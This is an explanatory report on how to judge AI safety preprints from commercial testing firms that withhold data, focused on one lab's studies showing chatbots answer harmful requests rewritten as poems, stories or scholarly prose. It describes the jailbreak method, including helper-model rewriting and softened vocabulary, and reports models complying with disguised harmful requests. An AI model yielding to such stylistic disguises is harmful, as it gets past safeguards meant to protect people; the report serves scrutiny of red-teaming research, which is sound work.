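# Evaluating AI safety research by commercial testing firms that publish no data

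## What these papers are and what they leave unpublished

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system will do something harmful, such as explain how to make a weapon, help a fraudster or write abuse on request. Many published evaluations test large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. One common form is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get around a model's safeguards. Results appear in the documents that developers release with new models, at conferences, in journals, and very often in preprints, which are papers that authors post online before or without peer review.

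Some of these preprints come from testing firms, companies that earn money by evaluating, red-teaming or securing other organisations' AI systems. Such a paper may report that a new kind of attack drew unsafe answers from a dozen well-known models and give a percentage for each, but include neither the prompts nor the answers. Readers then cannot see what was counted as unsafe. How far they can trust the percentages depends on who produced them, how, and which parts of the working are missing.

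### Who publishes safety tests, and who pays

A testing firm mostly sells private work. A client asks it to attack or measure an AI system, and the firm reports its findings to the client. Penetration testing, an older trade in which a company hires specialists to break into its own network under agreed rules, works the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual product of a penetration test as a detailed report that ranks weaknesses by severity and recommends fixes. When a testing firm writes a public paper, it does so in addition to this private work. DEXAI, which posted three preprints in 2025 and 2026, is a testing firm in this sense. So are security vendors, which also sell software, such as filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs or scanners that attack a customer's system automatically.

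AI laboratories make their money from models, which they test in-house before release, but they also buy outside testing. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions "red teaming vendors" and work with "specialized firms and academics". The laboratories also publish a good deal of research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues counted 383 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 795 from six American universities. Their sample has no separate category for testing firms, so it doesn't show how much those firms publish.

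Non-profit evaluators such as METR rely mainly on donations and grants, and on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation use public money and have tested some models before release. Consortia such as MLCommons pool the work of many organisations. MLCommons, whose corporate members pay dues, publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions).

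A common way to classify evaluations is by the evaluator's distance from the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes first-party evaluation, done in-house, from second-party evaluation, done under contract, and third-party evaluation, done independently. It lists the absence of conflicts of interest as one benefit of third-party evaluation. Testing firms fit this scheme awkwardly because a firm that tests a famous chatbot on its own initiative is independent of the chatbot's developer but may still gain customers if the result is alarming.

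Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers usually control the terms of outside evaluation, because it happens when they opt in or when they commission and pay for it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what such evaluators may publish have already begun.

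Demand for commercial testing is likely to grow. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028. They also list a California law that lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Publishing a paper is an obvious way to document a method, so the California law gives firms another reason to do it.

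### From prompts to a percentage

Official guidance on how to run these tests is new. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, issued a step-by-step guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do. It explicitly leaves out red-teaming and tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, but its general steps still apply to them.

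Suppose a firm wants to know whether a chatbot will help with fraud when the request is disguised. The researchers first decide what to measure and what counts as help. They then write the disguised prompts by hand, or use a script that has another language model disguise a list of plain requests.

Next, a program sends each prompt to each model and stores the answers. The answers depend on settings that include the exact model version, any standing instructions that precede the prompt, the maximum length of an answer, and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Even when these settings are fixed, the model can change. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or swap in a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone.

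Researchers then label each answer safe or unsafe. When there are thousands of answers, they usually use an automated judge, a second language model with written instructions on what counts as unsafe. Judges make mistakes, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

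The last step turns labels into the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = U / N

In the fraction U/N, U is the number of answers labelled unsafe and N is the number of answers the researchers scored. A hypothetical run of ten prompts on one model shows how much this fraction can vary.

| Prompt | What the model did | Judge's label | Human label | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | Safe | – | Yes |
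| 2 | Answered | Unsafe | Unsafe | Yes |
| 3 | Refused | Safe | – | Yes |
| 4 | Answered | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
| 5 | Refused | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| 6 | No answer (connection error) | – | – | No |
| 7 | Answered | Safe | – | Yes |
| 8 | Answered | Unsafe | – | Yes |
| 9 | Refused | Safe | – | Yes |
| 10 | Refused | Safe | – | Yes |

The judge marked three of the nine scored answers unsafe, so the ASR is 3/9, or 33%. If the researchers count the connection error as a safe outcome, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. If they instead let the human overrule the judge on prompt 4, it is 2/9, or 22%. If they do both, it is 2/10, or 20%. All four figures come from the same run, and if a paper prints only "33%", readers cannot tell which choices produced it.

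Repeated attempts can change the figure much more. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer one time in ten, whatever the prompt. If researchers send each prompt once, the expected ASR is 10%. If they send each prompt five times and count a success if any of the five answers is unsafe, the expected ASR rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the attempts are independent, even though the model is no less safe. Comparisons between papers often have similar problems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements".

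### What "no data" can mean

By the time a percentage reaches the page, an evaluation has produced at least nine kinds of material.

| Material | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text sent to the models, including any disguise around a plain request |
| Generating code | The scripts, and any instructions to a helper model, that produced or rewrote the prompts |
| Model versions and settings | Exact model names, dates, standing instructions, temperature, length limits |
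| Raw answers | The full text of every reply |
| Judge instructions | The rules given to the automated judge, and the name of the model that served as judge |
| Judge labels | The judge's verdict on each answer |
| Human labels | People's verdicts on all the answers or a sample, and how they settled disagreements |
| Exclusions | Which answers the researchers dropped, and why |
| Record-level results | One row per prompt and model, with the label and any exclusion, with or without the prompt text |

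A firm can withhold any subset of these, and some omissions limit the reader much more than others. A paper might print its prompts in full but withhold the answers. Outsiders could then try the prompts themselves, but they could not tell whether the original labels were fair. Another firm might judge its prompts too dangerous to release but still publish record-level results with a number in place of each prompt, as in the ten-row table above. That table would be useless to an attacker, but anyone could use it to recompute the rate under whichever rule they preferred. The least open papers offer only a description of the method, a few softened examples and a chart of percentages. People say that all three kinds of paper "did not release the data", so readers learn very little from that phrase without a list of what is missing.

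Testing firms are not alone in leaving information unpublished. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside party supplied these details 16.6% of the time and the developer never did.

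Some of that gap may arise because the audit draws on a community repository, which may lack settings reported only in a paper's appendix. Most of the benchmarks are also unrelated to red-teaming. Still, a temperature setting is about the easiest and safest thing an evaluator could publish, and it is hard to believe that evaluators who omit it are careful about everything else.

In the same audit, Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In the few cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time.

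Outsiders can check a published figure in three ways. Re-analysis means recomputing a study's results from its own data. Replication means running the study again with new material. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims, done to assure others that its statements are accurate. For the invented run above, re-analysis would show the choice of denominator, replication would show whether new prompts of the same kind still work on the model, and an auditor could confirm that the nine answers exist and match the firm's description.

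### What posting on arXiv certifies

arXiv, the repository where AI researchers post most of their preprints, does none of those checks. Before a submission becomes public, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the relevant field consider whether it is proper research, in acceptable form, of interest to the field and in the right category. They can reject work that is plagiarised or that seriously misrepresents data, though a moderator who has only the manuscript can't catch misrepresentation that isn't evident from it. arXiv states that moderation is not peer review, and its moderators give authors no feedback. arXiv does not require authors to deposit prompts, answers or labels.

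Several rules have tightened since late 2025, largely because of a surge in papers written with AI. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review at a journal or conference. The Decoder reported that ordinary research papers were unaffected. A firm can therefore post its own red-teaming experiment without peer review, but not a survey of other people's experiments.

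Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field before they can post on arXiv. An email address at a university or research institute is no longer enough. The rule keeps out some people with no connection to research, but arXiv tells endorsers that it does not expect them to read the paper in detail or verify that the work is correct.

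In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would impose a one-year ban on authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote for them, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiment. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints, according to CERN Courier. The rule covers only carelessness that is visible in the text, so a wrong percentage in a tidy table would not trigger a ban.

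arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). The same announcement introduced a limit of two new papers a month per author. Submissions kept rising anyway, reaching 42,000 by the end of the limit's first month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). With that many papers arriving, moderators probably can't give any one of them much time.

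Peer review is a stricter check. An editor or conference chair sends the paper to independent specialists, who read the method, question the conclusions, and can demand further analysis or recommend rejection. A reviewer of the ten-prompt study might well ask what happened to prompt 6. But reviewers usually work from the manuscript, and conferences differ in whether they require authors to share data. If the firm replies that it excluded one connection error, the reviewer will in most cases be unable to verify this.

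## One testing firm's three preprints

DEXAI is a company in Rome that evaluates the safety of AI systems. With Sapienza University it runs Icaro Lab, whose researchers come from engineering, computer science, linguistics and philosophy, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). Between November 2025 and April 2026 the lab posted three preprints, all reporting that well-known chatbots often answer harmful requests when someone rewrites them in an unusual literary style. After the first appeared, its authors told reporters that their prompts were too dangerous to publish. Five months later they put 3,600 similar prompts online.

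The same team used similar methods in all three papers but released different amounts of material with each, which makes the papers easy to compare. Three papers from one firm can't show how testing firms in general behave, because DEXAI may be more or less open than its competitors.

### The poetry study

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on 25 models from nine developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For the first experiment, the researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request about hacking, manipulation, an AI system escaping control, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They sent each poem once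 to each model and labelled 62% of the 500 answers unsafe. The rate ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each model got a single attempt at each of 20 poems, so one poem changes a model's score by five percentage points. Bisconti and colleagues cite the scores of GPT-5 (10%), GPT-5 Mini (5%) and GPT-5 Nano (0%) as a sign that smaller models resist better, but those scores represent two poems, one poem and none.

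For the second, much larger experiment, the researchers took 1,200 prompts from the MLCommons benchmark AILuminate and had a language model, DeepSeek R1, turn each one into verse. They ran both versions on all 25 models and collected about 60,000 answers. The models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of the original prompts and 43.07% of the rewritten ones. On average, every developer's models gave more unsafe answers to verse, with increases ranging from 3 percentage points for Anthropic to 62 for DeepSeek. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better on verse. The three GPT-5 models came out in the same order as before (6.14%, 3.73% and 1.47%), this time on 1,200 prompts each.

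This second result is better evidence because it compares the same requests before and after rewriting. Bisconti and colleagues describe pairing poems with prose versions of the same requests, but they print no prose results for the 20 handwritten poems behind the 62% figure. Some models might have answered some of those requests in prose too. The second experiment also left less room for selecting favourable examples, since the researchers discarded fewer than 1% of the automatic rewrites, and only because the rewriting had changed the type of harm.

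In both experiments, three language models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the 25 models tested. To check the judges, five people produced 2,100 labels on 600 answers, an average of 3.5 per answer. The 600 answers came from across the models, types of harm and types of prompt.

### What the poetry paper leaves out

Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between the people and the judges, but they give neither a percentage nor an agreement coefficient. A coefficient such as Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Without either figure, "strong" could cover quite different error rates. If people and judges agreed on 90% of the 600 answers, they would have disagreed on 60. If the judges had called all 60 unsafe while the people called them safe, the judges' unsafe rate for the sample would be ten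 percentage points too high.

The paper acknowledges that language models used as judges tend to overcount unsafe answers, but it calls its own rates a likely lower bound on the ground that its labelling was conservative. The comparison with human labels could have supported that claim, which makes the missing figure more important. The size of the human sample is also uncertain, since the introduction puts it at 5% of all outputs, which would be about 3,000 answers rather than 600.

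The authors also don't say how many poems they discarded, if any. Their results table calls the handwritten set the "Top 20 manually curated" prompts, which suggests they chose the best 20 from a larger set. If they wrote 60 and kept the ones that worked, the 62% would describe only their most successful third and would be much weaker evidence about verse in general. But DW reports that Federico Pierucci, one of the authors, said in an interview that the researchers wrote the first 20 poems themselves and the rest with the help of AI, which sounds as though they wrote only 20 by hand.

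None of the three preprints includes a competing-interest statement, in which authors declare any financial stake in their results. Seven of the poetry paper's ten authors do give DEXAI as an affiliation, and the contact address is at the company's domain. But the paper never explains what DEXAI does, so readers unfamiliar with the company won't learn that its business is evaluating AI safety. The only funding the authors acknowledge is partial support from an Italian public research project.

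Bisconti and colleagues print one harmless stand-in poem, which asks how to bake a layer cake. They also name the models and list the criteria for an unsafe answer. They do not print the real poems, the instructions they gave to the rewriting model, or the answers. They give the success rate of each poem across all models, and of each model across all poems, but not the 500 individual verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" for the 20 poems on the 25 models.

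### "Too dangerous" to share

The paper mentions safety only briefly, as the reason for leaving out operational details. Its authors said more to reporters. They told WIRED that the verse was too dangerous to share with the public and that the method is "probably easier than one might think" (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025). Another author, Matteo Prandi, gave The Verge a similar explanation. Landymore based a Futurism story on that interview, with the secrecy in its headline, *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*.

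Pierucci told DW that the team had no specialised author and that "maybe we were terrible poets". eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reported the same joke from Piercosma Bisconti, and that the lab planned a public challenge for experienced poets to write better attacks. It's not obvious how that plan fits with keeping 20 amateur poems secret.

The lab had published no answers, so journalists relied mostly on the percentages and the authors' own account. WIRED ran a headline saying that poems can help someone make a nuclear weapon. The judges labeled 56% of the answers to one poem on a nuclear topic unsafe, and 40% of the answers to another, but nobody outside the lab can check whether any of those answers contained usable detail. Landymore attributes a sentence about producing plutonium to a model that the researchers had tricked. In the paper, that sentence is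 in a short list of examples showing what counts as unsafe. The authors name no model beside it, and they don't make clear whether a model wrote it or they wrote it themselves.

Press coverage gave some figures that were higher than the paper's averages. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the handwritten poems worked in roughly 90% of cases. The paper gives an average of 62% and reports rates above 90% only for some developers. Landymore repeated the authors' statement that rewriting made attacks "up to 18 times" more successful. That figure fits one model, Qwen3-Max, whose attack success rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. Across all models, the increase was about fivefold.

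The less reliable of the two headline results also got more attention. Farrant's (2025) Euronews article, *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, led with the 62% figure. So did *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025), an automatically written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. A figure from 20 unpublished poems therefore entered a reference source that people may consult long after the news coverage.

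Bertuzzi called DEXAI "an AI safety evaluation company", WIRED called it a think tank, and Landymore called it a safety group. DW mentioned Icaro Lab and the university but not DEXAI. Only Bertuzzi's readers could easily tell that the company earns money from the kind of testing the paper reports.

Some readers objected quickly. The security expert Bruce Schneier posted the abstract on 28 November 2025 in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*. He disagreed with the decision to withhold the poems and wrote, "They should release their data." He gave no further argument in the post.

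David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI, was harsher. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes him as calling this sort of paper "an advert … shaped a bit like a paper". The same reader pointed out that most of the authors have ties to DEXAI, but was not sure about accusing them of bad faith. Another comment quotes Gerard asking why the researchers had used chatbots at all, and offers the defence that an attacker needs very little skill if a chatbot can do the rewriting. That is a good reason to use chatbots for the rewriting, but it doesn't support using them as judges, where the open question is whether they labelled the answers correctly.

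In their later interviews with DW and PC Gamer, Pierucci and Prandi discuss the findings but do not address the accusation of marketing. If they did want publicity, that would be more reason to ask for the 500 missing labels, though it would not make the 62% wrong.

### Forty stories and an offer of access

In January 2026 the lab moved from poems to short stories. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 stories by hand, each containing a harmful request, and tried them on the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They labelled 71.3% of the answers unsafe. Rates for individual models ranged from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout.

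The authors say that the new attack is not their main contribution. Much of the paper proposes research into why such attacks work, using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. That is a fair reason to keep the experiment short, but the abstract still reports the 71.3%, and the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence in the poetry paper. There is no large, automatically rewritten set this time. The authors predict that stories will succeed more often than direct requests, but they report no results for direct requests. They write that they calculated agreement among the judges and had people rate 5% of the outputs, but they give neither result. Three of the tables are labeled as covering only the ten best-performing prompts, although their overall figure is the same 71.3% as in the abstract.

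Bisconti and colleagues also compare the 71.3% with the earlier 62% and call the difference an escalation. The two figures come from different sets of handpicked prompts, so the gap may partly reflect which requests the team chose. The labelling criteria changed as well. In the poetry paper, an answer could count as unsafe simply because the model went along with a harmful request, and the second paper's list drops that criterion. A narrower definition should lower the rate if it has any effect, so it can't explain the increase, but it is another reason not to compare the numbers directly. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against this kind of apples-to-oranges comparison.

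The second paper is more explicit about data than the first. Its short ethics section says that the lab will not release the prompts or outputs, because they are harmful. The paper includes a story outline with the dangerous part removed, and says that qualified professionals can reproduce the set-up from what the paper contains. Researchers with a legitimate scientific interest may ask for more, and the lab will decide case by case, "solely at our discretion".

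At least readers of this paper know what is missing and whom to ask. But the offer has no criteria for who qualifies, no deadline for a reply and no outside body to settle disputes. The lab would choose who checks its work, and it could turn away a hostile critic without explanation. Reproducing the set-up with 40 new stories would still leave the lab's own labels unchecked.

### A benchmark on GitHub

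The third preprint, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026), again used the AILuminate prompts, this time rewritten by a language model in five literary or scholarly styles. It reports 7,047 items and 31 models, most of them newer than those in the first two papers. The unsafe rate was 3.84% on the original prompts and 55.75% on the whole benchmark, with rates for individual styles ranging from about 37% to 65%. Anthropic's models had the lowest unsafe rate on the rewritten prompts, at 16.73%.

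This design includes the plain-language comparison that the stories paper lacked, and the results suggest that the weakness reported in the poetry paper extends beyond one generation of models. But there is less human checking than before. The authors send uncertain cases to human reviewers but don't report having people label a sample of answers to measure how often the judges were right. They do print the judges' instructions in full, which neither earlier paper does.

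They also link to a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and data. Prandi explained the change of policy in PC Gamer's *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build*. The team had contacted the model developers about the weakness and heard nothing back, so they "decided to make them respond" by publishing the dataset. PC Gamer reports that the repository contains 3,600 prompts, about half of the 7,047 items in the paper. Neither the article nor the paper explains the difference. The public set may be only part of the benchmark, or the prompts and items may have been counted differently.

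Outsiders can run the released benchmark. Inspect Evals' *AHB*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made tests, gives the commands for running it on a model of the user's choice. The page specifies an exact version of the repository, so everyone who follows the instructions runs the same files. It refers users to the repository for the dataset, the scoring method and its validation. It also marks the code as external and advises users to review it first, so the listing is not an endorsement.

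Neither Inspect Evals nor the paper mentions the 31 models' original answers or the judges' labels as part of the release. PC Gamer noted that without the answers it is unclear how accurate or usable they were. Readers also cannot check the labels behind the 55.75% from the published material. Nor can they use the release to check the first paper's results, because verse is not one of the five styles.

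| Material | Poetry (November 2025) | Stories (January 2026) | Benchmark (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One harmless stand-in | Outline without the harmful part | 3,600 on GitHub, by PC Gamer's count |
| Instructions for automatic rewriting | Described, not printed | None needed (handwritten) | Described, not printed in the paper |
| Model names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature and length limits | No | No | Not in the paper |
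| Raw answers | Four short examples (two safe, two unsafe), possibly invented | No | Not in the paper |
| Judge instructions | Criteria only | Criteria only | Printed in full |
| Human labels | Number of labels, no agreement figure | Size of sample, no agreement figure | No sample reported |
| Exclusions | Under 1% of automatic rewrites; nothing on discarded poems | Nothing | Nothing in the paper |
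| Record-level results | No | No | Not in the paper |

One of the five published styles is the story format from January. The authors wrote then that disclosing the full template would make hazardous behaviour easy to replicate. Three months later they published prompts built on the same idea, and PC Gamer printed one of them at length. They may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought, or that pressure on the developers was worth the risk. Prandi's explanation fits the second possibility better.

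### The argument about European rules

From the start the lab addressed regulators as well as researchers. All three papers sort their results by the risk categories in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act. In the poetry paper, Bisconti and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate how robust a model is, and that regulators who rely on them should add stress tests with reworded prompts. The jump from 8.08% to 43.07% supports this, provided the labels are broadly right. Following the recommendation would also create more work for AI safety evaluation companies.

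The argument reached a policy audience on 20 November 2025, the day the study came out, when Bertuzzi covered it for MLex and presented the result as a safety gap that might breach the AI Act. The article reports the researchers' view that leading AI companies were not meeting the standards of the Act or the code. The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Neither the Commission nor the companies had commented when the article appeared, and no outside group had had time to repeat the experiment.

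In the third paper, Galisai and colleagues go further and write that probably none of the developers performs well enough to guarantee compliance with EU robustness requirements. They interpret the similar unsafe rates across their three risk categories, from 54.71% to 57.47%, as a "generalized governance failure". But they don't say what rate a model would have to stay below, so it is unclear what standard the developers have failed.

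The published pages are enough to show a further problem with the categories. An appendix lists which AILuminate prompts went into each EU category. "Cyber offence" consists of prompts about privacy and intellectual property violations, but a regulator who read that models failed 56.46% of the "cyber offence" tests would naturally think of hacking. "Harmful manipulation" includes violent crime, self-harm and pornography, among many other topics.

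## Which claims outsiders can test by repeating the study

DEXAI's papers make at least five kinds of claim. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test some of them, but others depend on files that only the company has.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it | Does that need the authors' material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A poem can get a model to answer a harmful request | One such answer, and someone able to recognise the harm in it | No |
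| Frequency | 62% of the answers to the handwritten poems were unsafe | The prompts, answers and labels behind the percentage | Yes |
| Comparison | GPT-5 resists verse better than Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same prompts, settings and judge for both models, and enough prompts to rule out chance | Not for a new comparison, but yes for checking the published one |
| Cause | Style alone gets past the safeguards | An experiment that changes the style and nothing else | Not for a new experiment, but yes for explaining the original result |
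| Compliance | Probably no developer meets EU robustness requirements | A legal standard, a test that measures it, and the developer's records | In part, along with material from the developer |

### One unsafe answer, or 310 of them

The easiest claim to confirm is that a failure exists. If a model refuses a harmful request in plain wording but answers the same request written as verse, the failure exists, regardless of what DEXAI did. The tester needs access to the model but no files from the lab.

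Outsiders can check that models sometimes comply with harmful requests written in verse, since most people can see when a chatbot has agreed to help a fraudster. More alarming versions of the claim, such as the one in WIRED's headline about help with a nuclear weapon, are harder to confirm. Checking that one also takes a specialist, because few people can tell whether an answer about enriching uranium would work.

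Failed attempts can't refute a claim that a working attack exists, because after a hundred refused poems another might still succeed. The poetry paper's title calls its attack "universal", a claim that one exception would refute. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like an exception, since its unsafe rate fell from 2.27% on the plain benchmark prompts to 0.60% on the verse. In the stories paper, however, Bisconti and colleagues call an attack universal if it has "non-trivial" success in every model family they tested. They give no minimum success rate, so it is unclear what would count as an exception.

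Repeating the study can't check the 62% figure, which means that the lab labelled 310 of 500 particular answers unsafe. Another team's poems would produce different answers, and even if 62% of those were also labelled unsafe, that wouldn't show that the lab had labelled and counted its own correctly. Only re-analysis of the lab's records could show that.

Some readers will take the 62% as an estimate for harmful poems in general. New poems would be a relevant test of that estimate, but it is less precise than it looks. Bisconti and colleagues report success rates for individual poems ranging from 24% to 84%. The ten most successful poems average 75% and the other ten 49%. If the 20 poems were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, a second draw of 20 could easily score 11 percentage points higher or lower. If "Top 20" means that the lab picked its best poems, a new set would probably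 score lower.

Outsiders can come closer to repeating the larger experiment, which produced the 43% figure, because the lab started from a published benchmark and described how it had a model rewrite the prompts. A second team could make 1,200 new poems in much the same way and measure the same effect again.

### Which model is safer

An outsider can compare two models by sending both the same set of prompts, which needn't be DEXAI's, and having one judge label all the answers. But the ranking may hold only for those prompts.

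In the lab's own results, the models ranked differently on poems and stories. GPT-5 Nano had the best score on the handwritten poems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the stories. Llama 4 Scout was near the middle of the table on poems and tied for the worst score on stories.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale by running 30 published attacks on ten models with a single judge. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, gave unsafe answers about 9% of the time on average. It fully resisted 15 of the attacks, but one worked 82% of the time. Attack success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. A testing firm that reported only one attack could have made the same model look safe or unsafe, depending on which attack it used.

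Comparisons across studies are even weaker. The unsafe rate on plain AILuminate prompts was 8.08% in the poetry paper and 3.84% in the benchmark paper by Galisai and colleagues five months later. The lab changed most of the models and two of the three judges between the two papers, so the lower rate is not clear evidence of progress.

Bisconti and colleagues also conclude that verse has a larger effect than MLCommons' own jailbreaks. Verse raised the unsafe rate by 35 percentage points in their experiment, while the jailbreaks raised it by 20 in MLCommons' tests. The researchers acknowledge that MLCommons used its own evaluator, which they could not fully reproduce. A fair comparison would need both sets of attack prompts, the same models and one judge.

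### Whether style is the cause

The abstract of the poetry paper states that "stylistic variation alone can circumvent contemporary safety mechanisms". To support the word "alone", an experimenter needs pairs of prompts that differ only in style. Turning a request into a poem usually changes its vocabulary, length and directness. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not isolate which features of the poems were responsible.

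The lab's follow-up on this question, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), tested 30 pairs of poems and prose requests on one model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers removed poetic devices from the poems, singly and in combination, and added them to the prose. Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 poems from successes into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. But making the prose rhyme required replacing some of its words, and the researchers attribute all seven changes to the loss of openly harmful vocabulary.

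They then tested vocabulary directly. When they put the harmful terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the models' behaviour changed consistently, though the paper gives no count. Swapping in fairly neutral words had no such effect.

The poems in the full set were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average. Sorokoletova and colleagues print the instruction given to the rewriting model, with its sample poems shortened. Besides changing the style, the model had to mask the request and make sure that the poem asked for practical guidance. A benchmark prompt that had not asked for practical guidance would therefore become more demanding as well as more poetic. In 2025 the lab said its instruction forbade any strengthening of the harmful content, but the printed version contains no such rule. The lab may have used a different instruction for the first study, shortened this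 one for print, or described it inaccurately the first time.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that success comes from unusual form combined with softer wording. Word choice can fairly be counted as part of style, but "style alone" then means something like "disguising a request helps", which earlier researchers had reported for encoded requests and for requests in rarely used languages.

An outside team could run a better test without DEXAI's poems by taking harmful requests from a public benchmark and writing each one four ways: plain prose, prose with softened vocabulary, verse with the original vocabulary, and verse with softened vocabulary. All four versions would have the same length and ask for the same thing. If models complied with verse in the original vocabulary no more often than with plain prose, poetic form alone would not be enough to increase compliance.

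### Whether a model falls short of the law

The compliance claim has no passing score, so more data would not settle it. Galisai and colleagues acknowledge that the EU Code of Practice also covers whether developers can demonstrate "structured and auditable control" over their models. A regulator would look for that in the developer's procedures and records, which a tester can't see by sending prompts to a chatbot.

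The study also tested models through their standard interfaces. Bisconti and colleagues note that real products may add filters and other layers, which could make the problem smaller or larger. An outsider who reran the whole benchmark and got the same 55.75% would have confirmed a useful finding about the models but would still not know whether any developer had broken a rule.

### Rebuilding attacks from the published text

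Fang and colleagues have the best numbers on how close outsiders can get to a study's results with only the paper. Before comparing models, they had to rebuild the 30 attacks. They used a team of AI agents in which one read the paper and drew up a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code line by line against the plan. The agents could also consult the original code for 22 attacks, but had only the paper's text for the other eight. Fang and colleagues then ran each attack on a model that its paper had used and, where practical, with the same judge.

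On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported. This average makes the match look closer than it was, because results that were too high cancelled out results that were too low. Individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the average gap in either direction was 5.7 points. Fang and colleagues also gave an attack a second round of repairs only if it had fallen more than 10 points short, which could raise the average but not lower it. The eight text-only attacks averaged about 4.5 points below the published rates, and the 22 with code averaged about 2 points above.

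Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both from the text alone and with the official code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text and 86.3% with the code, a difference of 19.8 points. The original papers had reported 77.0%, so the text-only versions were weaker than the published attacks and the versions with code were stronger. The code added about 5 points for attacks that use a simple template and 48.6 points for one with many components. It would probably add less for a typical attack, because the team chose these five partly because their rebuilt versions had beaten the published rates by the widest margins.

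A rate above the published one doesn't clearly confirm the claim either. The attack that came out 20 points above the published rate did so partly because the rebuilt version retried more persistently, which in effect made it a somewhat different attack.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to replicate a paper from its text, but they don't apply well to DEXAI's handwritten poems. All 30 attacks came from papers that reported results on one of two public sets of harmful requests, so Fang and colleagues could start from the same requests as the original authors. But nobody outside DEXAI has the requests behind the 20 poems. Most of the 30 attacks are also procedures that a programmer can follow, while a handwritten poem depends on who writes it.

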